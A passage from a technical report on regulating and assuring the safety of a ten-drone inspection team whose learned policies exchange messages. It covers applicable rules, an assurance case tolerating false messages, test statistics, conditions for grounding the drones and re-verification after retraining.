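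The 2023 text may be out of date. According to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a presidential memorandum from early June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons. Developers should therefore check for a newer version.

*The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes how the definition of an autonomous weapon is also in dispute. The Pentagon's chief AI officer said the department is building "an interoperable network of AI agents" to inform commanders (NDTV, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*). A Pentagon official said that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Such a network could therefore fall outside a policy on autonomous weapons, even if a false message between its agents misled a commander.

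### Binding duties and voluntary guidance

For cars, United Nations Regulation No. 157 has covered automated lane keeping since 2021. A broader UN regulation on automated driving was due for a vote in June 2026, and carmakers should check its status before planning for approval. The table compares the other documents.

| Document | Legal force | What it covers on wrong or missing messages |
|---|---|---|
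| AERoS | Voluntary | Robots that cannot communicate |
| British workshop report | Voluntary | Fallback modes, stated assumptions, an independent safety system |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Industry standard for road vehicles | A procedure for ranking attacks |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding on high-risk systems within its scope from December 2027 or August 2028 | Faults from other systems, attacks by unauthorised third parties |
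| EU aviation and machinery law | Binding, with detailed AI requirements still to come | Depends on those requirements |
| US Directive 3000.09 | Binding within the Department of Defense | Adaptive adversaries, degraded communications, jamming, spoofing |

AERoS, Article 15 and the directive's clauses on adversaries and causes of failure do not mention learned messages. The 2026 EU regulation's list of codes for the bodies that assess AI systems has an entry for "Agentic AI", but none for teams of agents or the messages between them. A developer who uses learned messages therefore has to work out what evidence is needed and persuade the regulator that it is enough.

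### An assurance case for the ten drones

The main claim in the drones' assurance case could be that no drone comes within five metres of a structure or another drone when flying at one named site, in daylight, in wind below the tested limit and with no other aircraft present. This would hold while up to two of a drone's nine incoming messages are wrong, and the fallback would keep the same distance when more are wrong or missing.

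Testing cannot show that a violation will never happen, so the developer and the regulator have to agree on a tolerable rate. Suppose they choose one violation in 10,000 flights. To show this with 95% confidence from test flights alone, the team would need about 30,000 flights without a violation. At 50 flights a day, that takes 600 days, and flights on the same day are not fully independent. The case therefore has to combine several kinds of evidence under five narrower claims.

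| Claim | Main evidence | Assumption to monitor in operation |
|---|---|---|
| The threat table covers the ways in which messages can go wrong | Threat and hazard analyses; an exercise in which a separate team designs attacks | At most two senders conflict with the rest; every key belongs to a listed drone |
| The drones are safe with up to two wrong messages | Certificate for pairs of messages; code that rejects headings through known obstacles; search for attacks in the simulator; flights among virtual structures | At least eight usable messages arrive, or the fallback starts; distances in flight match the simulator |
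| The fallback is safe when more messages are wrong or missing | Tests at the worst points of the route, including all ten drones at once; flights without attacks to count false fallbacks | Range finders pass a check before take-off; braking distances stay within the tested values |
| The drones' plans stay compatible | Tests that send conflicting messages to different drones while routes change | Logs never show two drones with permission to use the same gap |
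| The operator can handle simultaneous requests | A test in which all ten drones ask for help together | Each answer arrives before the drone has to leave its hovering place |

The second and third claims both rely on the range finders. A cloud of steam from one of the tanks could blind several of them at once, which could cause both the normal policy and its fallback to fail. The developer should either exclude steam releases from the operating conditions or add a sensor that works in steam.

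### When to withdraw approval

The developer and the regulator should agree before the first flight on what will end or suspend the approval. Otherwise people may be tempted to explain away a warning when grounding the drones would be expensive. For the ten drones, the conditions could be:

- A drone comes within five metres of a structure or another drone, except in a planned test. All ten stay on the ground until investigators have found the cause.
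- Three or more senders conflict with the rest, and nobody can explain why. The limit of two wrong messages may then be too low.
- A drone or a spare key goes missing. The operator removes its key from the list immediately. If the search for attacks did not assume an attacker who knows the policy, the drones stay grounded until the developer has repeated it on that assumption.
- Four false fallbacks occur within 100 flights. If the true rate were one in 100, this would happen by chance less than 2% of the time.
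- The weather, radio link or air traffic goes outside the approved operating conditions. The approval is then suspended until conditions return to the approved range.

One named person should have the authority to ground the team, and preferably somebody who is not responsible for finishing the inspections on time.

### What to repeat after retraining

Every retrained policy needs a new assessment, even if its average reward has improved. The developer can reuse some of the earlier evidence. The table also covers other changes that can invalidate evidence.

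| Change | What still holds | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained policy, same messages | Threat table; the count of clean pairs; tests of the separate braking controller | Search for attacks, test flights, switch to the fallback, false fallback rate |
| New message format or learned code | Tests of the separate braking controller | Threat table, certificate, and all tests that involve messages |
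| Different number of drones | Tests of a single drone's braking | Certificate, radio tests, operator's workload, landing places |
| New site | The count of clean pairs, if the team size and threat limits stay the same | Threat table, radio recordings, fallback tests, test flights |
| Newly published attack | Earlier results, as a record of what the developer tested | Threat ratings, search for attacks with the new method |

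Even a small change in team size can remove the guarantee. The certificate for two false messages requires each drone to receive at least eight messages. If two drones are sent away for repair and eight remain, each receives only seven, so the guarantee no longer holds, even though the policy and the attacker have not changed.

Retraining is harder to manage with learned messages. The threat table requires a trial of every update on one drone before the whole team gets it, so one drone runs the new policy while nine run the old one. All ten still share a format if the messages are fixed, but if they are learned, the updated drone may use a code that the others misread, and even its honest messages could mislead them.

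The developer could freeze the code and retrain only the part of the policy that chooses actions. Otherwise, the trial drone should fly alone first, and then the developer should test in a simulator every mixture of old and new drones that the update will create.
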